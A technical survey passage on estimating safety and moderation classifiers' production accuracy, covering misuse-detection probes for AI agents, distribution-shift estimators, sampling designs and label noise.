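More recently, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, they built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided each session into segments, such as a single request or action, each with its own label. With thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test segments and flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions. The validation set predicted the false positive rate well, but it came from the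 same mix of sources as the test set.

A language model supplied all the labels by answering a series of questions about the company's policy. If its answers allowed more than one conclusion, it left the segment unlabelled, and the researchers excluded it from the evaluation. Excluding doubtful cases can inflate a score, as it did for some malware classifiers, but here the researchers excluded only 99 of about 117,000 test segments.

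Errors in the remaining labels are a greater concern. The same process labelled the training data, so repeating that process's mistakes raises the probe's test score. Other labelling errors make the probe look worse than it is. In sessions that contained some harm, it flagged 21% of the segments labelled harmless, but many of these appeared harmful when the researchers read them.

Performance also depended on where the sessions came from. At a stricter setting, which allowed false positives on 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 92% of harmful sessions that the researchers generated automatically, but only 73% of those from deployment. The false positive rate was also higher on the deployment data, at 1.3% compared with 0.2%.

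The gap was wider when the researchers trained the probe only on generated sessions. It scored 0.94 on new generated sessions and 0.70 on sessions from deployment and outside suppliers, using a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10% and on which guessing scores 0.5. Adding deployment and supplier sessions to the training data raised the second score to 0.84 and barely changed the first. A team that tested only on its own generated data would have missed this improvement.

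The main test set overstated how often the probe would raise false alarms on live traffic. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, about a tenth of its rate on harmless test sessions. The test set evidently contained many more borderline cases than ordinary coding work does.

The ranking of filters also changed between test sets. The probe clearly outperformed three prompted language models on individual requests in the main test set, but all three scored slightly higher than the probe at low false positive rates on a separate public set of isolated cybersecurity requests. At the same threshold, the probe caught 95% of harmful requests in the main test set and 79% in the public set. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to other deployed systems is an open question.

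Even with the low false positive rate on coding sessions, most of the probe's flags would be false alarms if misuse were rare. About 45% of sessions in the main test set contained harm, and at the 5% setting the probe detected 94% of those, for a precision of about 93%. If only one live session in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.56% would give a precision below 2%. This is a reason to send flagged sessions to a second, more accurate filter before refusing anything.

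### What is known about live recall

Much more is publicly known about false alarms on real traffic than about the harmful requests that filters miss. When harmful requests are much rarer than false alarms, the share of random traffic that a filter flags is close to its false positive rate, so a company can estimate that rate with little labelling. Estimating recall requires finding the harmful requests that the filter missed among many more harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 5,000, the number Anthropic used, would probably contain none. Methods that detect changes in unlabelled traffic can't supply the missing labels.

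None of these studies reports recall on a random sample of live traffic. Their recall figures come from requests that people wrote, models generated or researchers gathered into a test set. The closest result comes from Reflection AI's deployment data, where the probe detected 92.5% of harmful sessions at the 5% setting. But about 45% of the sessions in that data were harmful, far more than in any plausible random sample of traffic. The selection process may have favoured misuse that is easy to recognise, in which case recall on live traffic would be lower.

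## Can production accuracy be estimated without labelling production data?

Production labels are scarce, but an organisation usually has plenty of unlabelled production inputs, along with its classifier's answer and confidence for each. Several methods combine these with a labelled test set to estimate production accuracy. Each method assumes something about how production data differs from the test set, and the organisation usually can't check that assumption using the unlabelled data.

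### Same inputs, different labels

Two platforms may receive exactly the same comments but have different rules about which ones are hateful. Any method that uses only the comments and the classifier's answers must give both platforms the same estimate, even if the classifier is 95% accurate on one and 80% accurate on the other.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues made this argument precise in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose an analyst knows the full test distribution, P(x, y), and exactly how often each input occurs in production, Q(x). The analyst can calculate an arbitrary classifier's production accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one Q(y | x), the probability of each label given the input in production. If they allowed two, some classifier would be more accurate under one than under the other, and the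 analyst could not tell from the data which was true. Determining production accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier for production.

It follows that no method can be right under every type of shift. Take a filter that flags every comment containing a listed slur and nothing else. Such comments make up 20% of its test set but only 8% of production. Under covariate shift, the share of slur-containing comments that are hateful stays the same. Under label shift, the share of hateful comments that contain a slur stays the same:

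| | Test set | Production under covariate shift | Production under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with a listed slur | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Base rate of hateful comments | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 58% | 80% |

The unlabelled production data are identical in the last two columns. Accuracy hardly differs between them, but the filter's precision is 80% in one and 40% in the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, in which the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier.

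Importance weighting papers often assume a type of shift, but *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. The organisation has to rely on outside knowledge, for example that a news event has increased the amount of abuse without changing its style. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a related problem, recommends stating the assumption, checking whether it determines the answer, and labelling production examples if it doesn't.

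### Reweighting the test set

An organisation that assumes covariate shift can use importance weighting. It gives each test example the weight Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs more common in production than in the test set count for more, and then calculates the weighted error rate. In the example above, comments with a slur get a weight of 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, and the others get 0.92/0.80 = 1.15. Each group contributed errors equal to 4% of the test set, so the estimated error rate is 0.4 × 4% + 1.15 × 4% = 6.2%, as in the covariate-shift column.

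The method also requires every kind of production input to appear in the test set, because weighting cannot account for a kind that is missing. The estimate is also unreliable when a kind is present but very rare in the test set. For example, if a kind has two examples in a test set of 10,000 but makes up 5% of production, each example gets a weight of 250, and the estimated accuracy on that 5% depends on only two labels.

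Real inputs have too many features for anyone to count how often each combination occurs. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell test inputs from production inputs and convert its scores into weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four filters for language models. Leong's weights were meant to adjust prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time, but estimating accuracy uses the same kind of weights.

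For three of the four filters, the second classifier perfectly separated test examples from production prompts, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the filter's internal representation of each prompt. Every test example therefore looked unlike production and got the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. In a check on one filter, the second classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data even when both groups came from the same source. It barely beat chance on held-out examples, so much of the apparent difference was overfitting.

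Compressing the representation to 32 numbers restored useful weights for two of the filters on one type of shift. For Llama Guard 3, the share of prediction sets containing the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the weights were now so uneven that 300 labelled examples carried about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. This was also a harsher test than pure covariate shift would be, because the labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful.

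### Working back from the flag rate

Under label shift, each class looks the same in production as in the test set, so recall r and the false positive rate f carry over. Only the base rate π is unknown. The share of inputs that the classifier flags is πr + (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

With a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 5% and a flag rate of 6%, the base rate is (6% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or 1.2%, which gives a precision of about 18%. If the false positive rate is 5.5% instead, the same flag rate gives a base rate of 0.6% and a precision of 9%. A test set with 2,000 harmless examples is too small to distinguish these cases, since its margin of error for a false positive rate of 5% is about one percentage point.

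The correction is much more reliable when the class is common. With a flag rate of 30%, the two false positive rates give base rates of 29.4% and 29.0%. For rare classes such as hate speech, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false positive rate can be as large as the base rate itself.

An organisation can also use the estimated base rate to correct individual scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes weighting each class's score by the ratio of its share in production to its share in the training data. For example, if a classifier trained on balanced data gives a comment a 90% chance of being hateful, and the production base rate is 1.2%, the corrected chance is about 10%. This correction works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities.

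The assumption behind label shift often fails. Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse raised false alarms only about a tenth as often on real coding sessions as on harmless test sessions. The formula would give a negative base rate for those coding sessions if it used the test-set rates. A negative base rate is obviously wrong, but if false alarms were more common in production than in testing, the error could be mistaken for a rise in misuse.

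### Using the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so researchers have tried to correct for this.

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. If a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 test examples, it gets 500 wrong, and the analyst finds the confidence cut-off that leaves 500 examples below it. These need not be the same 500 examples. The analyst then applies the same cut-off to production. If 12% of production inputs fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 88%. This assumes that the share of inputs below the cut-off equals the error rate in production, as it does on the test set.

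There is no general reason to expect the estimates to be accurate, but they often are. When the networks were tested on new ImageNet photographs or drawings of the same objects, the estimates were off by less than a percentage point on average. Errors were larger on a benchmark in which networks are trained on some subclasses of each class and tested on others, such as different breeds of dog. Across its four datasets, the average error was 4 to 10 points on the original subclasses and 7 to 18 on new ones. A long tail produces this kind of shift to new subclasses, and every other method in the comparison did worse on it.

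A single cut-off also may not suit every class. If 99% of comments are harmless, they almost entirely determine the cut-off, which may be wrong for the few that the filter flags. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the original method heuristic but effective, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

A simpler method, difference of confidences, estimates the drop in accuracy from the drop in average confidence. If average confidence is 98% on the test set and 93% in production, the method predicts that accuracy has also dropped by five points, so a classifier with 95% test accuracy would have an estimated 90% in production. The method can work even if the classifier is overconfident, provided it is overconfident by the same amount on both sets of data.

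In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) estimated the accuracy of 12 ImageNet networks on six natural distribution shifts without using labels from the shifted data. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Subtracting the drop in average confidence from the original accuracy reduced the error to about 7 points. They reduced it to 5 by using artificially distorted images to learn how a drop in confidence translates into a drop in accuracy.

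On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them, the better version's accuracy estimate was still off by 39 points. The networks assigned high confidence to many of their mistakes, so their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Users who reword abuse until it gets past a filter similarly select inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### Using agreement between classifiers

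Even when models' test and production accuracies fall along a line, finding that line normally takes production labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated it without production labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, on test data and on new data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line.

To estimate production accuracy without production labels, an analyst measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the test set and in production, converts the percentages to the probit scale, and fits a line. The analyst then applies that line to a network's test accuracy. For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A test accuracy of 80% is 0.842 on the probit scale, which the line converts to 0.544, or 70.7%. The line fitted to accuracies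 measured with labels gives 68.7%.

The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points. Baek and colleagues used a refined version that also draws on each network's own agreement with the others:

| New data | Agreement on the line | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
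| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The method's main advantage is that an analyst can see without labels when its estimates are likely to be unreliable. On the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, and the agreement pattern was visible without labels. The other methods in the table offer no such check. But the link between the two lines has been observed, not proved. If every network relies on the same shortcut, they can all agree and be wrong.

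The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks and could differ for other types of classifier, such as random forests. The analyst also needs at least three networks, but these can be versions of one network saved at different points in its training. With these, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet one. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the approach to large pretrained models.

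### A wider comparison

The early tests covered a limited range of shifts, many of them artificial distortions such as blur. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order of accuracy on the new data and −1 if the method reverses the order. A method could therefore score perfectly while overestimating every model's accuracy by ten points.

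Four methods did best overall: thresholded confidence, agreement on the line, a measure of how often a classifier's answer stays the same after a slight change to the image, and COTT, which compares the classifier's predictions on new data with the class shares in the test set. All four failed on many datasets. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, none of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7, the study's threshold for an effective method.

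Some of the high scores are also less useful than they look. Thresholded confidence and agreement both scored above 0.99 on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, but models rank in almost the same order on those sets as on the original, so accuracy on the original test set alone would have scored nearly as high.

The worst results came from three datasets where the new data consisted of a subgroup that contradicts a shortcut. In one, the models had to classify whether people were blond, and the new data contained only blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models tended to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. At most one method in ten was effective on each of the three datasets. COTT's rank correlations were between −0.83 and −0.88, so it tended to rate the least accurate models highest. This is probably because each subgroup contains a single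 class, so the predictions of a model that correctly labels everyone blond no longer match the class shares in the test set.

These methods do not fail just because they are applied to subgroups. Yu, Li and colleagues tested five methods separately on each class of a dataset without strong shortcuts and found average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. They conclude that shortcuts play a key role in the methods' failures.

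Garg and colleagues proved that thresholded confidence gives the right accuracy even as a shortcut becomes less reliable, but only for linear classifiers in a simple artificial task with two features, one of which always separates the classes perfectly. On the three real subgroups, however, the method's rank correlations were only 0.05 to 0.39.

### Testing whether accuracy has fallen

An organisation may not need to know a classifier's production accuracy if it can show that accuracy hasn't dropped by more than it can tolerate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The test returns "suitable" if the evidence shows that accuracy on new data is no more than a chosen margin below accuracy on the test set, and "inconclusive" otherwise. An inconclusive result can mean that accuracy has dropped too far or that there are too few inputs to tell.

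The test uses a small model to estimate the chance that each of the classifier's answers is right, based on signals such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. The organisation trains this model on labelled examples kept out of the test set, then averages its estimates over the test set and over production data. It compares the two averages with a non-inferiority test, which assumes that production accuracy is lower than test-set accuracy by more than a set margin unless the data provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

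Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, with the test's margin set to zero. The test never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than three points lower on the new data, but it sometimes did when the drop was smaller. This evidence is weaker than that many independent experiments would provide, because they all combined the same 46 sets of images and three models.

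The test is designed for covariate shift, and its error guarantee holds only if the organisation knows how far off the estimated chances are on both the test set and production data. Suppose they are right on average for the test set but two points too high in production. To allow a true drop of three points, the organisation has to set the margin at one point. Measuring the two-point error requires production labels, and the researchers suggest labelling a small production sample from time to time. They did not make this adjustment in their experiments, so the guarantee does not cover their good results on satellite images.

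### Changed inputs and rising errors

Many monitoring systems check only whether the data have changed. Leong built one that compares a safety filter's scores on the latest 100 or 200 prompts with its scores on earlier harmless prompts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest scores are, the statistic is at least 0.3. The system raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level that unchanged traffic rarely reaches.

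In 800 runs with four filters, Leong followed 500 harmless prompts with 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. In 694 runs (86.8%), the system raised an alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream with no change. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change.

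Leong stresses that these figures do not measure how well the alarm detects lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so the alarm would have gone off even if the filter had flagged every one of them correctly. A more varied set of harmless prompts can also set it off. For one filter, false alarms became 5.4 times as common when the harmless prompts came from a mix of sources, unless the alarm threshold was reset using similar traffic.

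Errors can also rise without any change in the inputs, for example when a company tightens its policy. A count of blocked items can miss new kinds of harmful content, because whatever the filter doesn't recognise is counted as ordinary traffic.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to monitor errors more directly. They train small probes on a safety filter's internal representations to estimate the probability that each of its decisions violates the company's policy, with one probe for decisions to pass an item and another for decisions to block it. The average of these probabilities estimates the filter's error rate only if the probes are calibrated to current traffic, so they treat a sustained rise in doubtful decisions as a signal to collect labels.

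They tested this by gradually adding a category of harmful content that was absent from the probes' training data. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but typically only once the new category made up about 11.5% of the traffic. Most kinds of input in a long tail never become that common. On unchanged traffic, the system raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs. A monitor that compared only the distribution of scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms.

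In a related experiment, a language model responded to each alarm by applying the company's policy to label a batch of 300 examples for retraining the probes. The procedure allowed up to four batches, plus 300 more labels to check the result. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this kept recall and the false positive rate within five points of their earlier levels, using a median of 600 labels. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79. In the other 35, recall must already have been acceptable before the retraining, so the alarm had detected a change in traffic that had not seriously reduced recall.

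The researchers also ran five longer tests that added new categories one after another. In two of them, the last category never triggered an alarm, so there was no audit to produce the labels that would show whether the filter was missing harmful content.

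## How many labelled production examples does a direct measurement need?

When unlabelled data is not enough to determine how well a classifier performs in production, an organisation can pay people to label a random sample of production inputs. The number of labels it needs depends on what it wants to measure. Measuring overall accuracy takes relatively few labels. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, 1,000 random items give a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points, whether the service handles a million inputs a day or a billion.

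Recall on a rare class costs far more, because only the positives in the sample count towards it. In the HateDay audit, an average of 0.7% of random tweets were hateful. At that base rate, 10,000 random items contain about 70 positives, and if the classifier catches 80% of them, its recall has a margin of error of ±9 points. Measuring a recall of r to within ±d at a base rate of π takes about

n = r(1 − r)(1.96/d)² / π

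labelled items. For a recall of 80%, this gives:

| Base rate | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 2,500 | 6,800 |
| 1% | 6,100 | 25,000 | 68,000 |
| 0.7% | 8,800 | 35,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 | 246,000 | 683,000 |

In the NaijaHate study, three people labelled each tweet in the random sample, so it took about 90,000 judgements to find the 49 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues say they didn't have the budget for a larger sample.

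### When a sample contains no errors

The usual formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when the sample contains no errors. The rule of three instead puts the true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, when n random trials produce no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A filter that catches all 70 positives in a sample could still miss about 4% of positives in production.

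Meta faces a similar problem when it estimates the share of Facebook and Instagram views that go to content that breaks its rules. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, reviewers find too few examples of some violations for a precise estimate, so the company publishes only an upper limit. One example it gives is a limit of 4 in 10,000 views for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit, since 3/7,500 is 0.04%.

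The rule applies to only one kind of input at a time. The combined probability of all the kinds absent from the sample, called the missing mass, can be much larger than the probability of any one of them.

### Why flagged items are not enough

Measuring precision takes few labels, even for a rare class. The organisation labels a random sample of flagged items and counts how many are positive. With 500 labels and a precision of 60%, the margin of error is about ±4 points. Many organisations already have people review flagged items, so they can get this figure with little extra work. But a test set built only from flagged items can't measure recall.

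Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords from a collection of 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. Its precision was 58% and its accuracy nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. A team that reviewed only the removed comments would not have known that the filter missed two thirds of all the toxic comments.

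The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that the term should mean precision and recall, because a platform could otherwise report whichever figure makes it look best.

### Sampling by score

Stratified sampling divides production items into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the N items, and a share p_h of its labelled items are positive, the estimated overall share of positives is Σ(N_h/N)p_h. The weights N_h/N correct for labelling a larger share of some strata than of others.

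Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million items. The organisation labels 500 flagged items and finds 300 positives, then labels 5,000 of the rest and finds 5:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Labelled | 500 | 5,000 |
| Positives found | 300 | 5 |
| Items each label represents | 20 | 198 |
| Estimated positives | 6,000 | 990 |

Estimated recall is 6,000/6,990, or 86%. But a count of 5 is compatible with a long-run average of about 1.6 to 11.7, so the filter may have missed between about 320 and 2,300 positives. From this uncertainty alone, recall could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. A simple random sample of 5,500 items would have estimated recall about as precisely, because nearly all of its items would also have been unflagged.

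Splitting the unflagged items by score can narrow the range. Suppose the 40,000 items with the highest scores contain 800 of the 990 missed positives. Labelling 2,500 of these items would find about 50 positives, each representing only 16 items. The other 950,000 items then contain 190 missed positives, and labelling 2,500 of them would most likely find none. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with up to 1,140 missed positives. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from positives that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, such as hate in unfamiliar slang.

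With a fixed budget, it is best to label examples from each stratum in proportion to its size, N_h, multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Strata that are almost entirely harmless need fewer labels relative to their size, but large ones still need many. The standard deviations are unknown at first, so Wei and colleagues estimated them from a small pilot sample in each stratum. They divided comments into strata using a separate classifier's scores. If that classifier is poor, the method is less efficient, but the estimate is not biased because people still supply the labels.

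In their simulations, the best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. For six Reddit forums, they projected that estimating how many visible comments were personal attacks would take 15% to 42% fewer labels. They labelled only 400 comments per forum, and in one forum only about six of those were attacks, so these projections are rough.

Sampling by score saves more labelling when the scores separate the classes well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, most of which score above 0.9. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of a random sample, reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

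Some teams leave out the weights. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, notes that weighting removes the bias but gives images in the huge lowest-scoring band an extremely large weight, and it uses unweighted strata instead. Unweighted scores can work for comparing classifiers on the same images, but they do not estimate production performance.

### Unequal chances of selection

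Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual items. Each item has a known probability of selection, p, and its label is weighted by 1/p, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Estimated recall is the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives in the sample. The estimated totals are unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection. Their ratio has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

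Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from existing safety classifiers. A small constant added to the score keeps low-scoring posts eligible. Across three policies, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. The figure Pinterest publishes internally covers only violations that users still saw, so calculating recall also requires a count of the violations that the filters correctly removed.

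Relying too heavily on the risk score to choose the sample makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few violations with low scores had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased but the interval widened by up to 63%.

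Labelling only the items that look most suspicious can't produce an estimate of recall, even with weighting, because the other items have no chance of selection. It is an efficient way to collect training examples, though. Rahman and colleagues report that labelling the posts a model rated most hateful, in repeated rounds, found about 80% of the hateful posts in their collection at half the original cost.

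### Active testing

*Active Testing* (2021) introduced a method that uses the labels collected so far to choose the next item to label. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts which items the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the method gives those items a higher chance of selection. The estimator must correct for selection probabilities that change at every step and for never labelling the same item twice.

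If the organisation labels M of N items and selects the m-th with probability q, the weight of that item's error is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

The estimated error rate is the average of each labelled item's error multiplied by its weight. If every remaining item is equally likely to be selected, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1, which gives an ordinary average. If an item has twice that chance and M is small compared with N, its weight is about one half. The estimate is unbiased whatever the surrogate predicts, provided every remaining item has some chance of being selected.

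A poor surrogate can still make the estimate imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) used 500 labels to evaluate classifiers on two standard image datasets. Plain active testing was less accurate than random sampling on both, probably because the surrogate predicted the classifier's errors badly. Both datasets have classes of equal size, so the comparison is weak evidence about rare classes. According to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), few methods of this kind suit rare classes and small labelling budgets, because many need hundreds or thousands of labels.

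### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model can label far more items than people can, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Prediction-powered inference measures those mistakes on a small human-labelled sample and subtracts them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator for an average:

estimate = (average of f over N items) − (average of f − Y over n items).

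To estimate accuracy, let f be 1 if the classifier agrees with the language model's label and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if it agrees with the human label and 0 if not. The N items have only the language model's labels, while the n items also have human labels. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the language model's labels are, as long as the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same production data and were not used to train or tune the language model.

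Suppose a language model labels 100,000 items and people label another 1,000. The classifier agrees with the language model on 90% of the items. On the 1,000, the language model wrongly confirms the classifier's answer 10 times and wrongly contradicts it 30 times, so its labels understate accuracy by two points. The corrected estimate is 92%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N),

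which comes to ±1.2 points, compared with ±1.7 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching it with human labels alone would take about 1,800 of them.

If the language model is poor, this correction can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies f by a number λ, set according to how useful the machine labels are. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, a λ of about 0.7 would reduce the margin to ±1.1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

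In this example, the language model is more accurate than the classifier it is checking (96% against 92%), but it may not be more accurate than a strong classifier. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, such methods cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Language models can also have low agreement with people on subjective tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on which of two chatbot answers was better only 68% of the time.

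More recent methods use human labels more efficiently. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined prediction-powered inference with active testing, which was more accurate than random sampling in nearly every comparison when both used 500 labels. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, send each item to a cheaper or more expensive set of machine labellers and use human labels where the most uncertainty remains. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that, unlike ordinary confidence intervals, stay valid if a team checks the results as they come in and stops early.

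Reviewers should also label the items before they see any machine's answer, so that their labels are independent of it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels tended to adopt them and worked no faster. Evaluating language models against the resulting labels raised measured F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

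### When labelling mistakes outnumber real cases

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. For a rare class, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can severely distort the result. Suppose the base rate is 0.7% and annotators wrongly mark 1% of negatives as positive. In a sample of 10,000 items, they would mark about 99 of the 9,930 negatives. Even if they also marked all 70 true positives, 59% of the 169 marked items would be wrong. A perfect classifier would flag only the 70 true positives, so its measured recall would be 41%.

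Carefully rechecking the 169 marked items would remove most of the false positives for little money. A majority vote of three annotators on every item would cut the 99 mistakes to about 3 if the annotators made mistakes independently. But people tend to disagree about the same borderline items, so the real improvement is smaller. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers had an F1 about three points higher than a single reviewer's, measured against experts' labels.

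Positives that annotators miss have less effect on the estimated base rate. Missing 10% of them lowers the estimate by only a tenth of its value. But if annotators overlook the same subtle posts as the classifier, those posts aren't counted among the classifier's misses, and recall looks too high.

Language models make the same kinds of mistake at greater scale. Pinterest uses them to label its daily samples, at about 5% of the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as real ones. The flag-rate formula from the previous section can correct for this, using the labeller's own recall and false positive rate, but when the class is rare, a small error in that false positive rate again distorts the estimate. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value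 takes about 96,000 random labels, by Wei and colleagues' figures. People would have to review about 96,000 negatives to check the labeller's false positive rate that precisely, which would cancel much of the saving. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when false positives become a noticeable share of it.

Changing the labelling model can also change the measurement when production hasn't changed. On one Pinterest policy, the recall of models available in early 2026 ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. Dobi and colleagues therefore test each model update against expert labels before relying on it.

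### Labels that arrive late or never

Some labels take time to arrive. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer reads a statement and complains, and the Swedish breast-screening trial needed up to two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. If a bank calculates recall too early, it counts unreported fraud as legitimate. Suppose its classifier blocked 200 fraudulent payments in March and missed 100, of which customers had reported 60 by the end of April. Recall would appear to be 200/260, or 77%, when it was 200/300, or 67%.

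The bank can wait until nearly all reports have arrived, but its figure will describe how the classifier performed months ago. Or it can estimate the total sooner by dividing the early count by the share of reports that normally arrive within a month. This estimate assumes that customers notice new kinds of fraud as quickly as old ones, which is least likely to be true in the long tail.

The figure of 200 blocked frauds in that example is also a guess, because blocking a payment hides its outcome. The bank eventually finds out about fraud it missed, but no customer will report a blocked payment as fraud, so the bank may never learn whether that payment was legitimate. Content moderation has the opposite problem, because people can still read a blocked post, but nobody reports many of the posts the filter missed. A classifier retrained on the bank's records would also learn nothing about the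 payments it had wrongly blocked, unless customers complained.

One remedy is to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. If the bank releases 200 of 10,000 payments that it would have blocked, and 150 prove fraudulent, estimated precision is 75%, with a margin of ±6 percentage points. Each released payment represents 50 that the bank would have blocked. The bank has to bear the losses from the 150 frauds, but it can reduce them by giving large payments a smaller chance of release and giving those it does release more weight in the estimate.

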